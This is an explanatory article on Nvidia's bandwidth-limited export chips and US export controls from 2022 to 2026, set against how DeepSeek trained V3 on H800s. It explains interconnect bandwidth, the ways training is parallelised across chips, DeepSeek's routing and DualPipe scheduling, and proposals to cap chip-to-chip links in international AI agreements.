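# Nvidia's bandwidth-limited export chips and training frontier models on them

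## What is chip-to-chip bandwidth, and why does training need it?

Chip-to-chip bandwidth, or interconnect bandwidth, is the rate at which data can move from one AI chip to another, usually given in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Training a large AI model is far too much work for one chip, so developers divide it among thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results throughout the run. If the links are slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait for data.

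From late 2022 to October 2023, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of its best AI chips with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, and DeepSeek (2024) reported results comparable to those of the leading closed American models of the time.

Some researchers would make slow links a term of an international agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sketches groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and an outside connection fast enough for the text a finished model produces but too slow for training traffic. This would lengthen a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to train a forbidden model after breaking the agreement.

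Breakout time is how long a state needs, once it decides to break an agreement, to reach the capability the agreement forbids. The term comes from nuclear agreements, where it commonly means the time to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about twelve. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to a pause in AI development and calls for a breakout time of two to three years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two leading AI powers. In its illustrative example, voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained once a country has less than about seven months to respond to a secret advance by the other.

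The H800 is probably a poor guide to how much training time a bandwidth cap would add. It roughly halved bandwidth inside each server, while proposed caps apply between groups of chips and are up to millions of times tighter.

### Why one model takes thousands of chips

Training needs chip-to-chip bandwidth partly because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and during training the chips must also store running averages for each one. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, puts the total at 10 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a chip with 96 GB of memory can hold fewer than 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, which would fill about 70 such chips and leave no room for intermediate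 results.

Time is the bigger reason to split training across many chips. DeepSeek used 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text. This would have taken one H800 about 300 years, but the cluster of 2,048 finished in under two months.

Adding more chips speeds up training only until the bandwidth between them becomes the bottleneck. How To Scale Your Model calculates this limit for training Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on Google's chips. About 18,800 chips could share the work before reaching the limit, and they would finish in roughly 17 days.

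### Nodes, NVLink and InfiniBand

A node is one server, which in the clusters discussed here has eight AI chips. The chips in a node exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link. According to Nvidia, switches let every chip in the node exchange data with any other at full speed, all at the same time. In newer systems, NVLink connects chips across servers, linking all 72 in a rack.

Data travels between nodes over a slower network. DeepSeek's cluster, like many others, uses InfiniBand, a type of network also found in supercomputers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes nodes in which each of the eight chips has its own InfiniBand card, rated at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia reduced the H800's NVLink bandwidth but not its InfiniBand bandwidth.

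Nvidia's NVLink figures add together the bandwidth in both directions, while InfiniBand figures normally count only one, so the two can't be compared directly. The H800's 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, for example, is 200 GB/s out and 200 GB/s in.

| Link, per chip | Both directions added (GB/s) | One way (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, H100 (the original chip) | 900 | 450 |
| NVLink, H800 (the export version) | 400 | 200 |
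| NVLink, GB200 (72-chip rack) | 1,800 | 900 |
| InfiniBand, one 400-gigabit card | 100 | 50 |

Real transfers fall short of these numbers. Zhao and colleagues got about 160 GB/s one way from the H800's NVLink and assumed about 40 GB/s for InfiniBand. So a chip in an H800 node can send data to its neighbours about four times as fast as to chips in other nodes. (Comparing 400 with 50 would give a ratio of eight, but the 400 counts both directions and the 50 only one.) With full-speed H100s, the ratio is nine to one on paper. The cut narrowed the gap between the two kinds of link, but NVLink was still much faster.

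### One training step

During training, the cluster repeats a single cycle many times. Training DeepSeek-V3 took well over 200,000 cycles of about 20 seconds each.

A training step starts with a batch of text, which for DeepSeek-V3 was about 63 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the model's layers in order. Each layer takes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, and computes a new list. After the last layer, the model predicts each next token, and the chips measure how wrong the predictions were.

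The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter. The gradient measures how much the error would change if that parameter changed slightly. Chips that worked on different text now have different gradients, so they exchange and combine them. Finally, a rule called the optimizer uses the combined gradients to update the parameters, and the next step can begin.

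In ordinary training, the next step cannot begin until every chip has the same updated parameters, so one slow connection can hold up the whole cluster.

### Four ways to divide the work

The way a developer splits the training job across chips determines what the chips send each other and how often. Developers use four main methods and combine them in large runs.

Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies exchange nothing during the forward pass. Once per step, they combine their gradients in an AllReduce, an operation that adds up the numbers from all the chips and gives every chip the total. The size of this exchange depends on the size of the model, not on how much text each copy has processed. Developers can therefore partly compensate for a slow link by having each copy process more text before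 it synchronises, but diminishing returns from very large batches limit this approach. Gradient traffic mostly goes between nodes, over InfiniBand.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip does part of every matrix multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before they can continue. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four of these combining steps, called AllReduces, per layer for every piece of text the model processes.

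An example shows how much heavier this is. Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers and represents each token by 5,120 numbers. Suppose the eight chips of one node split it by tensor parallelism and process a passage of 4,096 tokens. The activations at any one point are 4,096 × 5,120 numbers, which take up 42 MB at the usual 2 bytes each. In an AllReduce, each chip sends about twice that amount, or 84 MB. Four AllReduces per layer make 160 across the 40 layers, so each chip sends about 13.4 GB in total.

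The arithmetic for the same passage takes about a tenth of a second if each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second. At rated one-way speeds, sending 13.4 GB takes 0.03 seconds over an H100's NVLink, 0.07 seconds over an H800's and 0.27 seconds over InfiniBand. With InfiniBand, the chips would spend nearly three times as long sending data as computing.

In the same setup, each chip holds an eighth of the parameters, so its gradients take up 3.25 GB and it sends 6.5 GB in the AllReduce. That takes 0.13 seconds over InfiniBand, but it happens only once per step, and the node may process dozens of such passages in one step.

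This is why developers keep tensor parallelism inside a node, as *On the Impact of Intra-node Communication* (2025) explains. It is also why the H800's slower NVLink hurt this method most. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism.

Pipeline parallelism also divides the model, but between layers instead of within them. One group of chips holds the first few layers, the next group holds the following few, and so on. The groups only have to send activations forward across each boundary and the matching gradients back. In the example above, that would be 42 MB in each direction, which takes less than a millisecond over InfiniBand, so pipeline parallelism can work over slow links.

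Pipeline parallelism leaves some chips idle during each training step. The last group of chips waits for the first data to arrive, and the first group runs out of work while the others finish. Engineers call this idle time a bubble and shrink it by sending the batch through in many small portions. For DeepSeek-V3, Zhao and colleagues measured about 2 seconds of bubble in a 20-second step.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through just a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In each expert layer, DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. The experts sit on different chips, so at each expert layer the chips must send every token's activations to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back.

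Zhao and colleagues calculate the traffic for the finished model in use. Each token is represented by about 7,000 numbers, which are sent to nine experts at one byte each and returned at two bytes each, for a total of roughly 190 KB per token per layer. Larger batches do not help, because the traffic grows with the number of tokens. DeepSeek spread the experts of a layer over 64 chips in eight nodes, so much of this traffic had to cross InfiniBand, and DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation.

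In a large run, one chip usually belongs to several groups at once. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a run on more than 9,600 chips, in a cluster with eight H800s per node, in which every chip belonged to a data, a tensor and a pipeline group. Developers arrange these groups so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distance, and *UB-Mesh* (2025) finds that traffic in large training runs is indeed strongly local. A limit on links inside a node therefore affects different traffic from a limit on links between groups of nodes. The H800's limit, which applied inside the node, mainly affected tensor traffic, while a cap on links between groups of nodes would affect gradients, pipeline activations and any expert traffic that leaves the group.

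### When communication costs time

A transfer that takes a second need not make training a second longer. Chips can send data and compute at the same time, and engineers arrange the work so that as much communication as possible happens behind computation. This is overlap. If it is perfect, then as How To Scale Your Model puts it, the time for the work is simply the larger of the two:

time ≈ max (computation time, communication time)

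If nothing overlaps, the two add up. Real runs fall somewhere between.

Some traffic is easier than other traffic to overlap with computation. The gradients for the model's last layer are ready first, so the chips can send them while still working backwards through the earlier layers, and nothing has to wait for them until the update. Tensor-parallel traffic is harder to overlap, because the next multiplication can't start until the results of the last one are combined. Expert traffic has the same problem, and the usual solution is to keep two portions of text in progress, so that the chips compute on one while they send the other.

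According to the textbook, data-parallel traffic stays hidden behind computation when the number of tokens each chip processes per step is greater than the chip's computing speed divided by its bandwidth. For the Google chip in its example, with a single set of links, the minimum is 2,550 tokens. Halving the bandwidth doubles the minimum, but this doesn't slow training as long as the batch is big enough.

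Developers judge the overall result by model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of the chips' peak computing speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues measured 432 trillion useful operations per second on each H800 while training DeepSeek-V3, or 43.7% of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. A stricter count of useful operations gives 38.9%. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is twice as high, so the share of that peak would be lower.

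Slow links between chips, pipeline bubbles and waits for the chip's own memory all help keep utilisation below 100%. A low figure alone therefore does not prove that chip-to-chip bandwidth was the problem.

The slowdown factor measures the effect of a bandwidth limit more directly. It is the time a training run takes under the limit divided by the time it would take without the limit on the same number of chips. If the model and its arithmetic stay the same, the factor equals the utilisation without the limit divided by the utilisation with it, so a fall in utilisation from 45% to 30% means a factor of 1.5. The factor is hard to observe in practice because hardly anyone trains the same large model both with and without the limit.

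The slowdown factor does not rise in proportion to the cut in bandwidth, because chips can communicate while they compute. Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication, all of which happens during the computation. With half the bandwidth, communication takes 8 seconds, which still fits within the computation time, so the slowdown factor is 1. With a tenth of the bandwidth, communication takes 40 seconds, so the step takes 40 seconds instead of 10 and the factor is 4. With a millionth, a step would take 46 days, and a developer would have to switch to a method in which the chips synchronise far less often.

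## Why did the US limit bandwidth in 2022 and drop the limit in 2023?

In 2022 the United States set a two-part export test for the most powerful AI chips, based on computing speed and chip-to-chip bandwidth. Nvidia then slowed the links on its chips without reducing their computing speed for AI, and sold them to China in large numbers. US officials concluded that these chips were nearly as good for training as the originals, and dropped the bandwidth part of the test in 2023.

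### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule on 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to send China any chip that met both parts of the test, and in most cases the bureau would presume that the answer was no. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defines the two parts as follows:

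- **Bandwidth:** the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. The figure adds both directions and covers all the chip's connections except those to its memory.
- **Computing:** the chip scores 4,800 or more when its speed, in trillions of operations per second, is multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800.

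A chip that fell short on either part needed no licence under this test.

Both thresholds almost exactly match the specifications of the A100, which was Nvidia's leading AI chip until the H100 replaced it. The A100's NVLink runs at 600 GB/s. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give it a score of 4,992, which is 4% above the threshold.

The rule gives national security reasons for keeping such chips from China: AI can speed up military planning, help design weapons and power mass surveillance. It gives no separate reason for including bandwidth. The closest to one is in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). Kendler, then in charge of export administration, told companies that the restrictions applied only to chips that were both very powerful and able to send data to other chips very rapidly, and that the department had kept the measures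 narrow to limit the damage to trade. On this account, the bandwidth test was meant to make the rule cover fewer chips.

The bandwidth limit was a reasonable way to narrow the rule, because a chip with slow links looks like a poor choice for training a large model. The limit also spared gaming hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month, scores above 4,800 but has no NVLink, so exporters could keep shipping it to China.

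The 2022 rule included a control on whole clusters. According to Kendler, exporters needed a licence for items going into Chinese supercomputers that could perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second (100 petaflops) within a specified physical volume. This control did not limit how fast data could move between servers.

### How Nvidia complied

Nvidia had a replacement ready almost at once. The government had already told the company in late August 2022 that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese server makers were advertising the A800 by early November. Nvidia said the chip went into production in its third fiscal quarter, so production began by the end of October.

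The A800 is an A100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The 2022 rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so the A800 would still have been covered if Nvidia had limited its bandwidth with a software setting that customers could undo. Nvidia told Reuters that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

The H800 followed in 2023. It was a version of the H100 with a deeper cut in NVLink bandwidth, from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800 also has a PCIe link, the standard connection to the rest of the server, rated at 128 GB/s counting both directions. That brings its total to 528 GB/s, still under the 600 GB/s limit.

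A chip was restricted only if it met both parts of the test, so Nvidia could have cut computing speed instead of bandwidth. For the A100, a cut of about 4% would have been enough on paper, but the H100, which scores 15,832, would have needed a cut of about 70%. The bandwidth test allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip with more than three times the rule's threshold computing score.

The table compares the two export chips with the originals and with the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. The figures are for the versions used in eight-chip servers.

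| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Computing score under the rules | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | Usual network card per chip (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | 200 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | 200 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | 400 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | 400 |

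A fixed bandwidth cap restricts faster chips more, because they need data faster. The H800 computes about three times as fast as the A800, so the same 400 GB/s was a much tighter limit for it. For each trillion operations per second, the A800 has 1.3 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the H800 has 0.4, and the unmodified H100 has 0.9. The A800 therefore had more bandwidth relative to its computing speed than the H100, the chip the US most wanted to keep out of China.

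Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit speed to about 1 trillion operations per second, from as much as 67 trillion on the H100. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but AI training hardly uses it. The supercomputer control may explain the cut, since reaching 100 petaflops would take about 1,500 H100s but about 100,000 H800s.

### The network the rule left alone

The last column of the table shows no cut. Network cards are separate products that the server's builder chooses, and the 2022 test applied to the bandwidth of a single AI chip. A 400-gigabit card carries 100 GB/s, counting both directions, which fits within the H800's PCIe link and so within the 600 GB/s limit.

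The switches that join the nodes were also outside the rule. When a company asked about parts for routers and switches, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the 2022 controls "were not intended to apply to telecommunications equipment". The computer controls would not cover a router or switch even if it met their technical thresholds.

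Chinese companies could therefore connect H800 nodes with the same InfiniBand that American companies used for H100s, as DeepSeek did. The export limit slowed only traffic inside each node, whereas the caps proposed for an international agreement would limit traffic between groups of chips.

### Why the bandwidth test went

Observers disagreed about how much the cut mattered. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, judged by the specifications alone and told Reuters in 2022 that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data centre that uses thousands of chips together. A year later, *Wafer Wars* (Patel, Xie et al., 2023), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that the A800 and H800 performed nearly identically to the originals in real AI applications.

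Demand suggests that Chinese buyers found the chips good enough. Nvidia had warned that the 2022 restrictions put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. By October 2023, according to Patel and colleagues, it had shipped hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s to China. But buyers had few better legal options, so they might have bought the chips even if the slower links were a drawback.

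On 17 October 2023, the US replaced the test with one that did not include interconnect bandwidth. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rules, attributes the removal to public comments, recent technological developments and a review of the old rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, the Bureau explains more directly that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule does not name the chips, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the phrase to cover those that Nvidia and others had designed to fall below the thresholds.

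Officials gave a further reason at a briefing on 6 November. They had found that interconnect bandwidth was not the best measure of a chip's AI capacity, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US Clarifies, Strengthens Restrictions on Semiconductor Exports to China* (2023). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the criterion too easy to game.

(The 2023 rule contains one confusing passage. In reply to a comment about how to calculate the transfer rate, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the parameter. The new thresholds do not include it, and the press release announces its removal.)

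These are reasons for dropping a test that a chip could pass with any bandwidth under 600 GB/s. NVLink at 400 GB/s was still enough for training. The bureau did not consider how training would fare at a thousandth or a millionth of that bandwidth, so its decision is weak evidence about limits that tight.

The department was still interested in the connections between chips. At the same November briefing, Kendler pointed out that the rules limited individual chips, although networking many weaker chips together could achieve the same capabilities. In the edited text of her remarks, WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she asks companies for technical solutions that could put hard limits on the number of chips in a network. Such limits would be closer to those proposed for an international agreement than anything in the 2022 rule.

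### What replaced it

The 2023 rule uses two measures. Total processing performance is essentially the old computing score, renamed and defined more precisely. Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The A100, for example, has a score of 4,992 and an area of 826 mm², so its density is 6.04.

The second measure stops manufacturers from getting around the first by selling many small chips, each with a total below 4,800, that together do the work of a few large ones. Small chips made with advanced technology still have a high density, so the rule covers them.

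A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China, which the bureau will normally refuse, if it meets either of these conditions:

- its total processing performance is 4,800 or more
- its total processing performance is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 5.92 or more

A second tier covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips, with a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters have to notify the bureau before shipping these chips to China, and the government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence.

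Without the bandwidth test, the bureau needed another way to avoid restricting gaming cards. It now asks whether the manufacturer designed or marketed the chip for data centres. Bandwidth still has a small role because, according to CSET, a fast connection socket can count as evidence of data-centre design or marketing. Chips for other uses never need a full licence under these thresholds, but the most powerful ones, such as the RTX 4090, fall under the notification tier.

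The new rule ended legal sales of the A800 and H800 to China. *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023) notes that the density threshold of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04, and that the A800 has the same total and density as the A100. Because the rule no longer tested bandwidth, it treated the export versions the same as the originals. The restrictions on these chips took effect on 23 October, about a month ahead of schedule. Chips already in China stayed there, including those DeepSeek later used to train V3.

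### The H20 reversed the trade

Nvidia had another competitive chip for China, the H20, within months of October 2023, when Patel and colleagues predicted that it would not be able to design one. They expected the density rule to push Nvidia back to the technology of 2017.

The H20 has full-speed NVLink, at 900 GB/s, and faster memory than the H100, but its computing speed is 85% lower. Its total processing performance is 2,368, just under the second tier's 2,400 cut-off. Nvidia also kept the H100's large die, about 814 mm², which lowers the H20's density because the bureau divides performance by the whole area of the logic silicon. The result is about 2.9, below the other cut-off of 3.2. Because the H20 was under both cut-offs, Nvidia needed neither a licence nor a notification to sell it in 2023.

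For training, the H20 has the opposite weakness to the H800. Matching the peak speed of one H800 would take nearly seven H20s, but each H20 has about 15 times as much NVLink bandwidth relative to its peak speed as an H800. Arithmetic is therefore far more likely to limit its training speed than communication inside the node. Some companies have trained models on the H20, but it is better suited to running finished ones, because a chip that generates text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory.

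The H20 sold well. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in April 2025, and the US didn't restrict the chip until most of that quarter had passed.

### Changes since 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. In a notice to investors, Nvidia said the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made chip-to-chip bandwidth part of US export controls again, this time through an instruction to one company. In July Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant the licences.

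President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to China, and the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, more and faster memory, and NVLink at the full 900 GB/s. A Chinese company that can get it avoids both the H800's slow links and the H20's slow arithmetic.

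Few companies can get many H200s inside China. The first deliveries arrived in August 2026 under import licences that China grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US licences reportedly allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

Chinese companies can also use chips abroad without importing them. The 2023 rule stopped them from buying restricted chips for their foreign subsidiaries, but as CSET noted at the time, they could still rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

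## How did DeepSeek train a competitive model on H800s?

DeepSeek trained V3 by reducing the data sent between servers and sending most of the rest during computation. It also responded to the export limit by avoiding tensor parallelism, the method that slow NVLink hurts most. Most of the other techniques ease the InfiniBand bottleneck between servers, which the export limit did not affect, and they would have helped on H100s too.

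### The cluster and the model

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were in 256 nodes, with one InfiniBand card per chip. Zhao and colleagues write that these cards compensated for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's H100 servers normally have one card per chip as well. DeepSeek also wanted the cards for mixture-of-experts training, which depends on fast traffic among all the chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the company's previous cluster, gives this as the reason for planning one card per chip in the next generation of servers.

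DeepSeek wired the nodes together as eight parallel networks, or planes. The first chip of every node is on the first plane, the second chip is on the second, and so on. A chip can therefore directly reach only its counterparts in other nodes, and data for any other chip in those nodes makes an extra hop inside a node. This layout needs two layers of switches instead of three, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that this lowers the cost per connection from about $7,500 to $4,400. The design had room for 16,384 chips, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

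DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three are expert layers. Each expert layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, and each token uses eight of the routed experts. Each expert is a small network with 44 million parameters. The routed experts make up about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, but each token activates only 37 billion of the total.

This design greatly reduces the arithmetic needed. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But a mixture-of-experts model needs more bandwidth per operation because data has to move to and from its experts.

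DeepSeek divided the model's layers among 16 pipeline groups of 128 chips, with about four layers per group. Each layer's experts are spread across 64 chips, four to a chip, so each group has two sets of 64 chips, which process different text.

DeepSeek found that with this division, communication took about as long as computation. If the two had not overlapped, the chips would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

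### Training without tensor parallelism

Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because it is inefficient with the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. But tensor parallelism saves memory, because each chip stores only a slice of each layer and of its activations. Without it, DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways:

- The chips discard some intermediate results that are cheap to compute, and compute them again in the backward pass.
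- They store many of the remaining activations in 8 bits instead of 16.
- They keep the optimizer's running averages in 16 bits instead of 32, and each chip stores only a share of them.
- DeepSeek keeps an additional, smoothed copy of the model, which it uses to check progress, in the memory of the servers' ordinary processors.
- The chips that hold the first layers also hold the last ones, so that parts of the model that use the same tables of token representations can share them.

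DeepSeek says these savings made it possible to train V3 without tensor parallelism, but it does not report how much slower training would have been with tensor parallelism.

DeepSeek still uses the method to run the finished model, splitting the attention part of each layer across four chips. This adds traffic between the chips but shortens the wait for an answer, which matters only when people are using the model.

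### One token in one expert layer

Suppose a token's text is on the third chip of node A. That chip computes the attention part of the layer without exchanging data with other chips. It then has to send the result, a list of 7,168 numbers, to eight experts.

1. **Scoring.** The chip scores the token against all 256 routed experts. A small correction makes overloaded experts less likely to be chosen and underused ones more likely. DeepSeek updates the corrections after every training step, so that no chip gets far more work than the others.
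2. **Choosing nodes.** The experts sit on eight nodes, 32 on each. For each node, the chip adds up the token's two highest scores, then keeps the four nodes with the highest sums. The token goes to the eight best experts on those four nodes. DeepSeek calls this node-limited routing.
3. **Sending.** Suppose nodes B, C, D and E have two of the experts each. The chip rounds the 7,168 numbers to 8 bits and sends one copy, about 7 KB, over InfiniBand to the third chip of each of the four nodes.
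4. **Forwarding.** In each node, the third chip passes the copy over NVLink to the chips that hold the two experts.
5. **Returning.** The experts process the token and return their results over NVLink, this time in 16 bits. The third chip of each node adds up the two results and sends only the sum back to node A. There the original chip adds up the four sums and the output of the shared expert, and the token is ready for the next layer.

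The trip out is called dispatch, and the trip back is called combine. In the backward pass, gradients make a similar round trip.

The table shows how much InfiniBand traffic each measure saves for one token in one layer of the forward pass. It treats all the chosen nodes as remote, though sometimes one of them is the token's own node.

| Arrangement | Copies sent each way | Bytes per number, out and back | InfiniBand traffic (KB) |
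|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each expert | 8 | 2 + 2 | 229 |
| One copy per node, experts chosen at random | 5.3 on average | 2 + 2 | 152 |
| One copy per node, at most 4 nodes | 4 | 2 + 2 | 115 |
| The same with 8-bit dispatch | 4 | 1 + 2 | 86 |

Sending one copy per node cuts traffic by about a third, and the four-node limit cuts the remainder by a quarter. Eight-bit dispatch halves the outward traffic, but the results still come back in 16 bits, so total traffic falls by a quarter.

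A rough calculation shows why DeepSeek needed these savings. V3's training ran at about 273 billion tokens per day, which gave each chip about 11 microseconds to take one token through one expert layer, forwards and backwards. At a realistic 40 GB/s, the InfiniBand traffic for this takes about 4 microseconds. With none of the savings it would have taken more than 11, so the network would have had no time to spare even with perfect overlap. (DeepSeek does not specify whether its one-to-one ratio of communication to computation describes the traffic before or after these savings. This estimate fits the traffic before them better.)

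### How many experts NVLink can serve

Node-limited routing works because NVLink is faster than InfiniBand, even on the H800. DeepSeek puts the H800's NVLink at 160 GB/s in practice and InfiniBand at 50 GB/s. In the time that one copy of a token takes to arrive over InfiniBand, the receiving chip can therefore forward it over NVLink to this many experts:

160 ÷ 50 = 3.2

At an average of 3.2 experts per node across four nodes, each token could use 12.8 experts, which DeepSeek rounds to 13. Using 13 experts instead of eight would not increase communication time, because the extra copies would travel over NVLink while InfiniBand remained the slower link.

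The same arithmetic gives an idea of how much the export limit mattered here. V3 uses eight experts on up to four nodes, or two per node when it uses all four. To keep up with InfiniBand, NVLink then has to carry about 2 × 50 = 100 GB/s, well below the 160 GB/s it can deliver. An H100's NVLink would deliver about 360 GB/s at the same efficiency, enough for seven experts per node, but V3 would not have used the extra capacity for this traffic.

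If Nvidia had cut NVLink's bandwidth further, to less than about 100 GB/s, NVLink would have become the slower link, and DeepSeek would have had to change its routing or accept longer transfers. This threshold is based on average traffic, and real traffic comes in bursts, so problems could start at a somewhat higher bandwidth.

The four-node limit restricts the model because a token cannot always go to its eight best experts. Zhao and colleagues say DeepSeek tested its routing on smaller models before the main run, but they give no figure for any loss of quality.

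### DualPipe

Besides reducing the traffic, DeepSeek had to keep the chips computing while data was in transit. One portion of text does not provide enough computation to fill that time.

DualPipe, the pipeline schedule that DeepSeek designed for V3, overlaps communication with computation by pairing two portions of text, one in its forward pass and the other in its backward pass. It splits a pipeline group's work on each portion into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine, then interleaves the steps so that the chips compute attention for one portion while they carry the expert traffic of the other. DeepSeek reports that the schedule can completely hide both the expert traffic and the transfers between pipeline groups.

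Some of the work in the backward chunk can wait. Earlier layers need the gradients for a layer's inputs immediately, but nothing needs the gradients for its parameters until the end of the step. The chips can therefore compute the parameter gradients whenever they would otherwise be idle. This idea comes from *Zero Bubble (Almost) Pipeline Parallelism*, which reported up to 15% faster training than the common schedule at similar memory use.

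DualPipe also feeds text into the pipeline from both ends, half at the first group of chips and half at the last. This shortens the idle periods at the beginning and end of a training step, but each group has to hold two parts of the model, one for each direction.

DeepSeek compares the idle time, or bubble, with that of two older schedules. In 1F1B, the common one, each group alternates between forward and backward chunks. ZB1P is a version of Zero Bubble. In the formulas, PP is the number of pipeline groups, F is the time for a forward chunk, B is the time for a whole backward chunk, W is the part of B spent on parameter gradients, and F&B is the time for an overlapped pair.

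| Schedule | Idle time per step | Copies of the parameters | Activation memory | Example without communication | Example with heavy communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1)(F + B) | 1 | PP | 45 | 90 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1)(F + B − 2W) | 1 | PP | 15 | 60 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W) | 2 | PP + 1 | 14 | 28 |

The examples use 16 groups, as in V3, and one unit of time is how long the arithmetic in a forward chunk takes. Without communication, a forward chunk (F) takes 1 unit, a full backward chunk (B) takes 2, the parameter-gradient part of a backward chunk (W) takes 1, and an overlapped forward and backward pair (F&B) takes 3. In the heavy case, communication takes as long as computation, so F and B double to 2 and 4. W stays at 1 because it needs no expert traffic, and F&B stays at 3 because the pair's communication overlaps completely with its computation.

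DualPipe is hardly better than ZB1P when there is no communication, but its bubble is less than half as long as ZB1P's when communication is heavy. The gain is even larger in the main part of the step, where a forward and a backward chunk together take 3 units instead of 6. This comparison is unfavourable to the older schedules because it assumes they hide no traffic, when engineers can add other kinds of overlap.

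Some of V3's training work could not be overlapped with other work. In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, paired forward and backward chunks took about 14 seconds of each 20-second step. Unpaired forward or backward work took 3.6 seconds, and most of the rest was idle time, known as pipeline bubble.

The second copy of the parameters takes up only about 1.3 GB of each H800's 80 GB of memory. DeepSeek spread the experts over so many chips that each chip holds only about 640 million expert parameters per copy, at 2 bytes each.

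Other researchers found that DeepSeek could have avoided the duplication. Sea AI Lab's *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* points out that half the chips in the schedule mirror the other half. It removes the mirror half and joins the remaining stages into one path, so no group has to hold a duplicate. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) also concludes that the two-way part is unnecessary. Pairing forward and backward chunks, which hides the traffic, does not depend on it.

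### Processor blocks for communication

Even when communication overlaps with computation, moving the data takes up part of the chip. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do its computing, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them (15%) for expert traffic during training.

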